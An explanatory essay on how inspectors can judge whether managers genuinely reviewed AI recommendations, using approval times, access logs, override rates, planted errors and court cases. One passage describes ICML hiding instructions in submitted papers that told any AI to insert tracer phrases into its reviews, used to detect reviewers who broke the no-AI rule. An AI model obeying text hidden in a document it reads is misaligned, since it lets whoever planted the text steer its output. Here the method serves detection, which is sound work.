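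If the documents and the former employees are right, the signatures were a formality. But PxDx applied a fixed list, written by people at Cigna, of which tests to pay for, so this doesn't show that the software made its own judgments. Nobody then considered whether a particular patient was an exception. Cigna refused to pay Nick van Terheyden $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer who read his records found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

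### Files that the decision-maker never opened

Sometimes the decision-maker takes plenty of time before approving but doesn't read the attachments. Joseph McQueen, an American living in Australia, automatically lost his visa in 2019 because of a prison sentence. He asked the minister to restore it and sent handwritten pleas, letters from his partner and children, certificates and medical information. The minister chose to decide the case himself and refused.

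In the Federal Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2022), the minister had had the papers for more than 30 hours, so the time alone could not show that he hadn't read them. The judges still agreed with the trial judge that he had read only the officials' summary and draft reasons. Part of the evidence was the binder's layout. The request for a decision was on the first page, the draft reasons came after the decision form, "sign here" tabs marked the pages that needed a signature, and there was no suggestion anywhere that he read the attachments. None of the pages had any marks on them. The trial judge, who had read the attachments, thought they would take at least an hour, which for 230 pages is about the pace that *Po'oi* would have required. The minister had also travelled from Canberra to Sydney in those 30 hours, and the proof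 of his decision was a photograph of the binder open on someone's lap in a car, which suggested haste.

This evidence is weaker than in *Carrascalao*, since it is easy to imagine the minister having a spare hour in a day and a half. The judges gave the lack of markings only a little weight. The inference was reasonable because all the signs supported it and the minister gave no account of what he had done. In his signed reasons, the minister said he had considered McQueen's documents. The judges thought he had probably treated the summary as equivalent to the documents, so the statement could be wrong without being a lie.

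The minister then stopped disputing the finding and argued that he had not needed to read the documents. All seven judges of the High Court of Australia agreed with him in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), and his refusal stood. A minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate and gives "a full account of the essential content", including the facts that matter to the decision and the force of the arguments. The summary need not reproduce the handwriting, the tone or every repeated plea. McQueen lost because he could not name anything essential that the summary had left out or got wrong.

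A minister cannot always rely on a summary alone. A law may require him to read certain documents personally. If the summary includes a request that he look at a particular document, he must at least consider whether to do so. Some arguments lose their force when summarized, and some documents may be unsuitable for summary. If the summary leaves out an important fact that he had to consider, his ignorance of it does not make the decision valid.

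An unopened attachment does not by itself prove a rubber stamp. The inspector has to compare the attachment with what the manager did read. Suppose page 60 of the engineering study warns that the site floods and that drainage would add $3 million. If the AI's assessment includes the warning, the manager could weigh it without opening the study. If the assessment omits the warning, and nobody told her about it, the access log proves that she approved the warehouse without considering the flooding.

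### When an AI writes the summary

The High Court of Australia was dealing with summaries by officials, and its reasoning depends partly on the nature of a government department. The law attributes the department's collective knowledge and its mistakes to the minister. People had worked through McQueen's letters to produce the summary, and the minister could have asked them about anything unclear. The front page of the binder included "please discuss" as a possible answer.

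The company may have nobody like that. If the manager reads only the AI's summary of 150 pages, possibly no human has read the engineering study since the applicant sent it in. The inspector should check whether *anyone* opened the attachments. If an engineer on the manager's staff spent two hours reading the study and confirmed the AI's account, the manager is in much the same position as the minister. If the log shows no human reader, she trusted an account that nobody had checked.

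An AI that recommends a project also chooses which facts the manager sees, but this weakness is not new. McQueen's officials did both jobs, and the only draft reasons they gave the minister were for refusing. If an AI makes the same error in every file, such as leaving out objections from local staff, the error may be harder to notice, but it is also easier for an inspector to find, since comparing ten summaries with their attachments could expose the pattern.

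A careful manager might reasonably rely on an AI's summary if the company regularly had people check such summaries against the source documents and she knew the results. She would still be judging the project through the AI's description of it, which Baum and Laux distinguish from independent judgment. Whether that is enough depends on what the company promised. The High Court decided only that a minister with a competent department may lawfully rely on a summary, which doesn't settle whether a manager or her AI decided to build a warehouse.

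### Innocent explanations

A fast approval or an unopened file can have an ordinary explanation, and usually some other record will confirm it or make it implausible.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| She already knew the project | Earlier versions that she opened; emails in which she discussed it | Important pages that were new since she last saw it |
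| She read it on paper | Print logs; marked-up copies; a colleague who handed her the folder | No print job by anyone before the approval |
| She discussed it in a meeting | A calendar entry and minutes that mention the project's problems | A ten-minute meeting with 15 projects on the agenda |
| The case was simple | A short file; one fact that settled it, stated in her rationale | Equally fast approvals for long and contested files |
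| She reviewed several files, then signed them together | Access on earlier days, spread over the files | Files that she first opened after signing, or never |

An inspector can test a claim that the decision-maker already knew the file by counting only the new pages. In the 2019 *Chetcuti* case, the minister had seen 16 of the 20 attachments when he made his first decision, but one of the four new ones was the 46-page document that took more than 20 minutes to read. Even if he had remembered everything else, 11 minutes would not have been enough.

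Access logs don't record what someone reads on paper. The minister in *Po'oi* worked from printed stacks on tables in and around his office, so a log of the electronic files would have shown only the staff who printed them. A liaison officer described in court how she and her colleagues checked every printed attachment against the index, and the judge accepted that the minister had received the full set, but her evidence did not show how much of it he read.

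Discussion can replace reading if the other person knows the file. In an older Australian case that the judges in *Carrascalao* relied on, a minister's adviser had read the public's submissions for him. The court found no sign that the two had discussed them, and held that the minister had not considered the submissions. A manager who spent 40 minutes questioning the project's engineer may have learned more than she would have from reading the study, so an inspector who finds an unopened attachment should check her calendar for such meetings before drawing a conclusion.

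Simple cases are more often rejections than approvals. If a proposal lacks a compulsory permit, a manager can properly reject it in one minute and ignore the other 150 pages. Approving a proposal takes longer because she has to be satisfied about everything that matters. Averaging the times for approvals and rejections together is therefore a mistake.

Signing in batches may be the weakest evidence that a manager didn't review the files, even though it looks the worst in an approval log. Suppose 12 files as long as the warehouse file arrive on Monday, and the manager approves them all between 16:50 and 16:53 on Friday. The inspector should compare the reading time for the whole batch with the whole week, much as the judges in *Carrascalao* also tested the full 43 minutes against both cases together. The manager could easily have read the 12 assessments, which takes one hour, but reading the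 12 complete files takes over 38 hours, so she can't have read them all unless she did almost nothing else. Cigna couldn't rely on this explanation if its former employees are right that its doctors had no patient files to read at any stage.

### A file can be open with nobody reading it

A long time between opening a document and approving it doesn't prove review either, because the document can stay open while the manager answers email, eats lunch or goes home. The minister in the 2020 *Chetcuti* case began on the papers at 1 pm one day and decided at about 2:56 pm the next. A log of start and finish times would have shown almost 26 hours, but his office confirmed that he had worked on the papers for a total of one hour.

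Some systems record which pages of a file appeared on the screen, as well as when the file was opened and closed. If the log shows that only pages 1 to 3 of an 80-page study appeared, the manager did not read the rest in that system, however long the file stayed open. Her calendar or her activity in other programs may show that she was doing something else while it was open. Even a complete record of scrolling shows only that the pages were displayed, not that she read them.

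Times also become less informative once managers know that someone checks them. A manager who hears that inspectors look for approvals under ten minutes can open every attachment, wait ten minutes and then approve. A specific reaction to the file's contents, such as a corrected figure or a question about page 60, is harder to fake. The liaison officer in *Po'oi* remembered that the minister had set aside another of that weekend's cases until staff gave him a transcript of an audio recording among the attachments. That is better evidence that he was looking at the attachments in that case than even a long approval time would be.

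## Do identical reasons and near-total agreement with the AI show a rubber stamp?

An inspector who finds no specific reaction in one file can look for one across the whole year. Suppose all 200 of the manager's rationales consist of the same three sentences, and she followed the AI's recommendation every time. She may have approved the recommendations without reading the files, but neither pattern is strong evidence of a rubber stamp until the inspector knows what she did when the AI was wrong. Officials were pasting standard reasons into files long before they had AI, and a manager whose AI is nearly always right should nearly always agree with it.

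### How alike are the reasons?

To compare two rationales, a program can cut each one into overlapping runs of three words and compute

*similarity = runs in both texts ÷ runs in at least one of them*

The similarity score is 0 for texts that share no three-word runs and 1 for identical texts. Suppose one note reads "Within budget, engineering study satisfactory, risks acceptable" and another differs only in having "inconclusive" in place of "satisfactory". Each note has five runs, and they share two of the eight distinct runs, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25, although both obviously follow one template. If the program compares single words instead, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Scores for short notes depend heavily on the method, so an inspector should compare only scores produced by the same method.

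A language model can also turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program can then compare the lists. This method detects reasons that an AI has reworded from file to file, but it also gives high similarity scores to two honest rationales about similar warehouses.

No particular score separates a template from a rubber stamp, so the best comparison is with the same office before it used AI. The 200 rationales form 19,900 pairs, and the program averages the similarity of all of them. If the average is 0.7 now and was 0.7 in 2021, the AI didn't cause the uniformity. The managers in 2021 may also have signed files without reading them, but they weren't leaving the decisions to an AI. If the average has risen from 0.2 to 0.7, the inspector should check whether the rise began when the AI arrived or with another change, such as a new form from the legal department.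 The two years must also contain similar kinds of projects, since similar projects deserve similar reasons.

AI can make reasons less uniform. In the NEH list, every grant that the staff had flagged carried the same stock phrase, while ChatGPT wrote a new sentence for each of the others. Searching the list for identical reasons would therefore have turned up the grants flagged by staff instead of those with reasons written by ChatGPT.

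### Canadian visa refusals

Canadian courts have heard many complaints about uniform reasons, most of them involving a tool called Chinook. The immigration department developed it in 2018 to handle a growing number of temporary visa applications. It displays an applicant's details in columns and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, stress that, according to the department, Chinook is an Excel-based tool that contains no AI and doesn't recommend decisions. If that is right, these cases show how uniform reasons can become when people make the decisions.

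In the Federal Court's *Mirrajaby v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), an Iranian woman and her son had applied to spend two weeks with her husband, who was working in Canada. An officer refused both applications with identical notes. The phrase "any accompanying family member(s), if applicable" shows that the notes drew on a template. Only two sentences were about this family, and they dealt with the husband's work permit and his ability to support his relatives. The judge saw nothing wrong with template wording in itself, but he set the refusals aside because the notes did not explain why the finances the family had documented in detail were insufficient for a short visit. The matching notes are little proof of a rubber stamp, since mother and son had asked to make the same trip to the same host.

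Imran Ilyas argued that no human had refused his visa, because the reasons were boilerplate, three entries in the department's system had the same time to the second, and he could find no officer's name. In *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the Federal Court judge found no evidence that Chinook had decided alone, and pointed out that the system listed the officer's identification number. The matching times are weak evidence, because software that saves several entries at once would produce them however long the officer had spent on the file.

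Ilyas won anyway, because the notes called his business purpose "insufficiently substantiated" and never said why. The government's lawyers suggested that he had provided no itinerary or other documents about his plans. The judge agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had written it down, but would not add it afterwards. The court set the refusal aside because it was not explained, so the officer may still have considered the case and had a good reason.

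The most thorough attempt to prove that officers weren't really reviewing files came in the Federal Court case *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Lawyers for Fatemah Mehrara, who wanted to study management in Canada, showed that the officer's sworn statement resembled another officer's in a similar case. They also calculated how little time was available for each application. The judge called these arguments speculative because lawyers might have supplied the similar wording, and the calculation rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed.

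He also kept the legal presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence, but he said an applicant can rebut it by showing that the reasons don't address an important piece of evidence. Mehrara had described in detail how the course would help her business, but the officer doubted the logic of her plan without responding to those details. The judge therefore set the refusal aside, though he found no link between the error and Chinook.

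Officers can write working notes in Chinook, which its manual compares to a "post-it note", but at the end of each day the department deletes everything Chinook generates. The judge accepted that such notes are evidence of an officer's thinking but considered them marginal at most, because a court reviews the reasons the officer finally gave. He did warn that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". An inspector who wants to know whether the officer thought about the case at all would value the notes more than the reasons.

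Applicants also lose these cases. Yazdani (2026), in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, reports that the Federal Court dismissed an entrepreneur's complaints of "mass refusal" and inadequate reasons. In another case, over a visa refused in November 2024, the court repeated its usual test that boilerplate is acceptable if the conclusion follows from the premises, or if the wording gives no cause to doubt that the officer considered the facts.

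In Ms Bahrami's Federal Court case, the judge remarked in passing that an officer had used the boilerplate "with the usual grammatical mistake", which concerned the word "weaken". A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared phrase, because two officers might independently write that an applicant's ties are weak but are unlikely to make the same slip. Even so, a shared mistake proves only that both officers used the same text, not that either ignored the file.

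These judges asked whether the reasons fitted the particular application, and an inspector can test for that by taking 20 rationales, deleting the standard wording and project names, and asking a colleague to match them to the files. If the colleague does no better than chance, the rationales contain nothing about the projects. The manager may still have thought about the projects, as the officer in *Ilyas* may have done, but the rationales are no evidence of it. Passing the test is weaker evidence than it once was, because an officer using Chinook had to type any specific detail himself, whereas an AI can put three correct facts about a warehouse into every rationale without the manager's help.

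### Why a perfect reviewer may never override the AI

The *agreement rate* is the share of AI recommendations that the reviewer accepts. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error and objects to nothing else will agree 98% of the time. The company should therefore hope to see a high agreement rate.

A complete absence of overrides may look more suspicious. If the AI errs in a share *ε* of cases, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that this perfect reviewer records no override in *N* decisions is

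*(1 − ε)^N*

With a 2% error rate, the chance that the AI makes no errors in the company's 200 decisions is 0.98^200, or about 2%. With a 0.5% error rate, it is about 37%. The table also includes a careless reviewer who catches only one error in ten.

| AI's error rate | Errors expected in 200 decisions | Chance of no override: perfect reviewer | Chance of no override: careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
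| 5% | 10 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 2% | 4 | 2% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 82% | 98% |

If the AI errs in 2% of cases, the careless reviewer is about 38 times as likely as the perfect one to go a year without overrides. At 0.5% the careless reviewer is two and a half times as likely to do so, and at 0.1% the two are almost equally likely. The same approval log can therefore be strong evidence of careless review or almost none, depending on the AI's error rate, which isn't in the log. The inspector can't rely on the company's word for that rate and would need an independent expert to redo a sample of the decisions.

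Funding decisions complicate this because many of them have no clearly right answer. Two competent managers who judged the same proposals separately might disagree on one in ten. A manager who formed her own view each time would then disagree with the AI fairly often, even if it never made an outright mistake. If she had a one-in-ten chance of disagreeing on each proposal and overrode the AI whenever she did, the chance of no overrides in 200 decisions would be less than one in a billion. She might sensibly defer to the AI on close calls, so the real chance is higher, but a record with no overrides would still need an explanation. The company could measure how often its managers disagree by having two of them judge 30 old proposals without seeing the AI's recommendations or each other's answers.

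An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose an AI makes recommendations on 200 projects and gets 10 wrong, and two managers each review all 200 and override eight. The first manager overrides eight of the wrong recommendations, while the second overrides eight correct ones, perhaps because she has heard that inspectors are suspicious of perfect agreement. Both agree with the AI 96% of the time, but when the AI is wrong, the first agrees 20% of the time and the second always agrees. The inspector should try to find out how often a manager agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

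### Override rates in three public systems

Public bodies recorded very high agreement with scoring tools well before managers had AI assessments to sign. The best-known figures are several years old and concern fairly simple formulas, but they show that a low override rate can mean many different things.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks had the final say, and they changed fewer than 4% of the profiles. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly. The program calculated each profile from 24 answers, 16 of them entered by the clerk, and some clerks chose answers that would influence the result. A clerk who did this and then accepted the profile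 would appear in the log as agreeing with the computer, although she had decided the outcome herself.

The rules discouraged open disagreement too. Clerks had to justify a profile only if it departed from the program's advice, and the Berlin research institute HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. An inspector should therefore look at changes to the inputs as well as overrides. If the company's manager corrects a figure and reruns the AI's assessment, she may agree with the second recommendation because her correction led to it.

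Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, among other risks. About 100 officials, called validators, review its ratings. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, from around 2021, a senior official says that validators agree with the algorithm's rating in at least 95% of cases. The article also reports that, in official data from 2014, more than four in five of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong.

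These figures alone don't show that the validators were approving a mostly mistaken tool, because the prisons had revised the tool between the two dates and the validators could not know who would reoffend. If 18 of every 100 inmates rated as higher risk reoffend, the rating may have been fair for all 100, because it describes a risk. A failed prediction counts against a validator only if information available at the time should have made her doubt it.

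In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), professionals who used RisCanvi said they would not want a fully automated system, but that algorithmic support helped them double-check difficult cases. Someone who uses the tool to check a view she already holds can agree with it 95% of the time without deferring to it. However, people may describe their habits more favourably than logs of their work would justify.

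The third system is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. An officer enters her answers, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

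Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, infers from this figure that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". That goes too far, because careful officers would also have kept the automatic result whenever it was reasonable. Eticas has better evidence, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that officers raise the risk score less often when they feel overworked. A woman's danger doesn't depend on how busy the officer is, so overworked officers were probably accepting some scores they would otherwise have raised. Eticas had no access to the system's internal data, so this finding needs confirmation. An inspector with an approval log and a calendar can check it by comparing busy periods with quiet ones.

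An overall agreement rate can also hide one-sided review. Officers could raise a woman's score only if it was not already at the highest level. Similarly, a recruiter may study the applicants an AI scored highly and never look at the rest. The inspector should therefore calculate a separate rate for each kind of recommendation.

Officers accepted some scores that were disastrously wrong. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low in 2022 and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. AlgorithmWatch describes an earlier case, in which Itziar P. reported her husband's threats in February 2018. She had recordings of him saying that they would all end up dead. The police issued a low-risk report, and that September he killed their two young daughters.

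Killings after a report are rare, about one in 10,000 according to the psychologist in charge of VioGén, so a death doesn't prove that the officer overlooked a visible danger. In the second case, an inspector would need to know whether the officer had heard the recordings. If so, he had evidence that might have led someone thinking about the case to question the score.

### Planting a known mistake

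These rates are limited because nobody knew in advance which recommendations were wrong. The company can avoid this problem with a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed in an AI assessment. For example, someone prepares an assessment that gives a cost of $14 million for a project whose attached budget totals $17 million, and puts it in the manager's queue among the genuine ones. If she questions the figure, she has caught the error. If she approves the project, a colleague cancels the approval before any money moves, and the company records a miss.

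The choice of mistake determines what the test measures. If figures within the assessment don't add up, the test measures whether she read it. If a figure contradicts the budget, the test measures whether she opened the attachment. If only an engineer would recognise the flaw, the test measures whether she was competent to judge the project.

One miss proves little, because a careful manager who catches 90% of such errors will miss one in ten. She would miss three in a row only once in 1,000 times. Showing that a manager catches almost nothing takes many tests. If she misses all of five seeded errors, her true catch rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If she misses ten out of ten, it could be as high as 26%.

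Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a large experiment with real users of Claude Code, an AI system for programmers that can ask for permission before it acts on the user's computer. Users approved 97% of individual requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans it presented for a whole piece of work.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but it acknowledges that most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone can't show this. The rejected plans show that people who use this tool refuse things, at least when the question seems worth their attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an AI's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Someone who has just corrected a plan may feel that she has already made the decision and approve the individual steps without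 checking them. She has exercised real judgment, although nobody is making sure that the steps follow the plan. Similarly, a manager at the company might spend January arguing over the year's investment programme and then sign each project in seconds, so her agreement rate on projects would understate her influence.

To find out whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with that of a clearly dangerous one. Approving it had no harmful effect. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more earlier requests.

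Anthropic published these results to promote its own alternative to manual approval, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. This may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester faced only one dangerous request, so the 13.6% is the group's catch rate and not any one person's. Refusing a computer command takes seconds, while finding a flaw in a $14 million project may take an hour, so the percentages don't transfer to the company's managers.

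The 143 testers who refused the planted request may have approved everything else, so approval rates alone would barely have distinguished them from the testers who missed it.

### Did her attention lapse, or had she stopped reviewing?

Suppose the manager approves a project in November even though the AI's assessment misstates its cost by $3 million. The inspector then has good evidence that she didn't compare that project's assessment with the budget. The company will say that she was tired, and that one lapse in November has no bearing on what she approved in March.

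Some research supports that defence. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and report that people who have settled into fast thinking don't easily switch in the middle of a task. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment also fits a gradual loss of attention. But about 83% of testers missed the planted request even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, so most of the misses need another explanation, such as testers who never intended to read the requests or who didn't recognise the danger.

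If she didn't review the November project, her sign-off was a rubber stamp, whether she was exhausted or indifferent. She might instead have thought hard about the demand forecast and overlooked the cost, in which case she did review the project, but badly. If she didn't review it, the reason matters for the other 199 decisions. If her attention lapsed on one long afternoon, most of them may have been genuine, but if she had stopped reading altogether, few of them were.

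A series of seeded errors, spread over the year and over different kinds of projects, can help to separate the possibilities.

| Pattern in the results | Likely explanation | What it suggests about her other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| She catches errors early in a batch and misses them late | Attention fades | Those early in a batch are more credible |
| She misses obvious errors at all times, in files she never opened | She signs without reading | Most are probably rubber stamps |
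| She catches wrong totals but misses flaws in the engineering | She reads, but lacks the expertise | She could judge the budgets but not the designs |
| She catches errors in large projects and misses them in small ones | She rations her attention | Approvals of large projects are more credible |

Even a clear pattern applies only to the conditions in which the company tested her. If the number of proposals doubled in the summer, her November results are a poor guide to how well she checked proposals in March. Her trust in the AI may also have grown during the year, so she could have checked properly in the spring and stopped by the autumn.

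Catching the planted errors doesn't fully prove genuine review either. A manager who knows about the tests may learn to look for mismatched totals and ignore everything else. The planted errors may also be easier to notice than the AI's real ones. If the AI tends to leave out objections from local staff, a test made of wrong figures won't show whether she would notice the omission.

An inspector who arrives in December can't plant mistakes in files that the manager signed in March, but the AI has probably made real mistakes that can serve the same purpose. An expert rechecks the assessments against their attachments, lists the errors that a careful manager should have noticed, and counts how many this manager corrected. At an error rate of 2%, the year's 200 files would contain about four errors. Even if she corrected none of them, her true catch rate could still be slightly over half. A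 better AI leaves even fewer errors to count, which is a reason to require tests with planted mistakes before the year begins.

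## How should the signs be combined, and how often would the inspector be wrong?

Without planted mistakes, an inspector has to rely mostly on fast approvals, unopened attachments and uniform reasons, all of which also occur when a person really made the decision. How strong such a sign is as evidence depends on how often it occurs in decisions made by people and in decisions delegated to the AI, and on how common delegation was overall.

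### One sign

In a larger company, 50 managers might each approve 200 AI recommendations a year, or 10,000 in all. If they left 500 of these decisions to the AI and reviewed the other 9,500 themselves, the *base rate* of delegation is 5%. The inspector flags every approval that came too soon for anyone to have read the file on screen. This catches 60% of the delegated decisions. It also flags 10% of the reviewed ones, because some managers read on paper or already know the project. The percentages in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

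The inspector therefore flags 300 delegated decisions and 950 genuine ones, so only 24% of the flags are right. Fast approvals are six times as common among delegated decisions as among genuine ones, but there are 19 times as many genuine decisions.

The six is the *likelihood ratio* of the sign, and it gives a shortcut:

*odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The odds of delegation were 500 to 9,500, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by six makes them 6 to 19, which is 24%.

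A flagged manager here has a 76% chance of being innocent, even though the false positive rate is only 10%. Lawyers call confusing these two figures the prosecutor's fallacy. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) explain it in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society on hospital staff suspected of murder. Their example is a medical test that detects nine in ten cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 100. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 in 12 chance of having it. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, similarly warns that at a base rate near one in 1,000, any test that isn't nearly perfect gives more false positives than true cases.

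### Two signs

Suppose the inspector also checks the access log. Managers opened no attachment in 70% of the delegated decisions and in 15% of the genuine ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. If the two signs are independent within each group, meaning that a fast approval doesn't make an unopened attachment more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply to 28. Both signs then appear in 210 delegated decisions (70% of 300) and about 142 genuine ones (15% of 950), so 60% of the decisions with both signs are delegated.

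In a real office the signs are unlikely to be independent. An engineer who has followed a project for two years can approve it quickly without opening the attachments, so one innocent cause produces both signs. If half of the fast genuine approvals also lack an opened attachment, 475 genuine decisions have both signs. Only 31% of the decisions with both signs (210 of 685) are then delegated, which is little better than the 24% from speed alone.

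Managers could still have opened no attachment in 15% of all genuine decisions. So an inspector who measured each sign separately, even perfectly, would get the same four percentages either way and couldn't tell whether the answer was 60% or 31%. The inspector also has to count how often the signs occur together in genuine decisions.

The base rate matters at least as much. *Twelve Guiding Principles and Recommendations for Dealing with Quantitative Evidence* (Balding, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) advises anyone who cannot justify a single starting value to try a range.

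| Base rate of delegation | Probability after a fast approval | After both signs, if independent | After both signs, if half the fast genuine approvals have both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 22% | 8% |
| 5% | 24% | 60% | 31% |
| 20% | 60% | 88% | 68% |
| 50% | 86% | 97% | 89% |

Requiring both signs also makes the inspector miss more delegated decisions. In the example, the inspector would miss 290 of the 500 because they show only one sign or neither. A decision with neither sign is probably genuine, though, because fewer than 1% of such decisions are delegated.

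### When two signs are really one

The best-known example of careless multiplication is the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother accused of killing her two babies. Dawid (2008) recounts how an expert witness took the chance of one unexplained infant death in a family like hers, 1 in 8,500, and multiplied it by itself to get about 1 in 73 million. This treated the two deaths as independent, but siblings share genes and a home, so whatever put the first baby at risk may have put the second at risk too. No statistician testified at the trial, and nobody seriously challenged the calculation.

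Signs can be independent among innocent cases but linked among guilty ones, as with the two free detectors that Visokay and colleagues ran on web pages. The tools' false flags were almost independent, but their correct flags overlapped. Both tools flagged the same 58% of AI texts in a benchmark, compared with about 52% if their correct flags had been independent. Because the tools seldom wrongly flag the same text, a flag from both is strong evidence. By contrast, false alarms from fast approvals and unopened attachments probably overlap, since expertise and paper copies cause both kinds at once.

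Visokay and colleagues kept a third detector, Pangram 4, out of their main calculation. Including it would have meant counting the same evidence twice. It comes from the same developer as one of the other two detectors, and it missed 36% of the AI texts that detector missed but only 4% of those that detector caught.

An inspector who lists "rarely comments" and "nearly always approves" as two signs risks doing just that. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review AI-written code, found that the more a reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their comments tended to fall (a rank correlation of −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a steady rate wrote as many as before. Declining attention would explain both changes, but better code would also explain them, at least in part.

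Ordinary signs rarely settle a single case. Moving from a 5% base rate to a 95% probability takes a combined likelihood ratio of 361. To provide that alone, a sign that appears in 60% of delegated decisions would have to appear in fewer than one in 600 genuine decisions. One extreme fact may reach that ratio more easily than five ordinary ones that share a cause. For example, an approval two seconds after a 150-page file first reached anyone in the company might be enough.

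### Judging one manager

A pattern across one manager's files is stronger evidence than a flag on one file because it can rule out chance. It can't rule out an innocent cause that affects most of her files, however many are counted. A manager who reviewed everything should have about 20 fast approvals in 200, and one who left everything to the AI should have about 120. If a manager has 110, chance can't explain it. But she may be the company's only expert on warehouses, or she may print every file, and either would make most of her approvals fast.

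Green and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals. Jane Bolding, an American nurse, was the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist put the chance of a coincidence at about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted Bolding in 1988 because the figures showed only that she was present. Dutch judges convicted another nurse, Lucia de Berk, after she couldn't explain the deaths among her patients. Independent experts later found many possible causes that the investigators had missed or ignored, which helped to free her. A manager may also be unable to explain her fast approvals if she doesn't know that the software sends her the shortest files.

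Searching many records for suspects also makes a false alarm more likely. If one honest manager in 100 would show a certain odd pattern by chance, the chance that at least one of 50 honest managers shows it is roughly 40%. An inspector who searches all 50 records for the strangest one should therefore expect to find something odd, even if every manager is honest.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a much stricter test before it punished anyone in 2026. Some of its peer reviewers had agreed not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted paper for any AI to include two particular phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The method, from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), limits the chance of making even one false accusation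 across all the reviews. ICML set that limit at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review.

The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people. They rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of these reviewers. But they removed reviewers from the pool only if more than half of their reviews were flagged, which applied to 51 people. Even this evidence proved only that someone had used an AI while composing the review, and the organisers said they were not judging anyone's intentions. The signs in office records are far less precise. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, the inspector would wrongly flag 95 of the 9,500 genuine decisions.

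### Judging the whole company

The company as a whole is easier to judge, because the inspector doesn't have to know which flags are right. A standard correction from medical statistics is enough:

*share delegated = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)*

In the example, 12.5% of approvals are fast, so the formula gives (12.5 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 5%. The inspector could report that managers left about 500 decisions to the AI, but could not confidently identify any one of them.

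Researchers estimate the spread of AI text in this way. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applies the formula to scientific papers, using a false positive rate based on papers from 2020–22. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) made a similar kind of estimate by comparing a whole collection of peer reviews with known human and AI texts. It found that AI had substantially modified roughly 7–15% of the sentences in reviews for machine-learning conferences, without classifying individual reviews.

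However, a small mistake about the false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the true rate is 12% instead of 10%, the same flags imply that managers delegated only 1% of the decisions. If it is 8%, they delegated nearly 9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) adds that the formula assumes the same error rates throughout the collection, so rates from head office may not apply to a branch where everyone prints the files. The method also needs many decisions. With 10,000 approvals, the margin of error from chance is about 1.3 percentage points, but with the original company's 200 approvals it is about nine, which makes an estimate of 5% nearly useless.

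A company-wide figure can also hide very different situations. The 500 delegated decisions might come from all 50 managers each signing ten files unread, or from two or three managers who never read anything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that a few very busy reviewers largely determined the averages in one large firm's code reviews, so it relied on medians.

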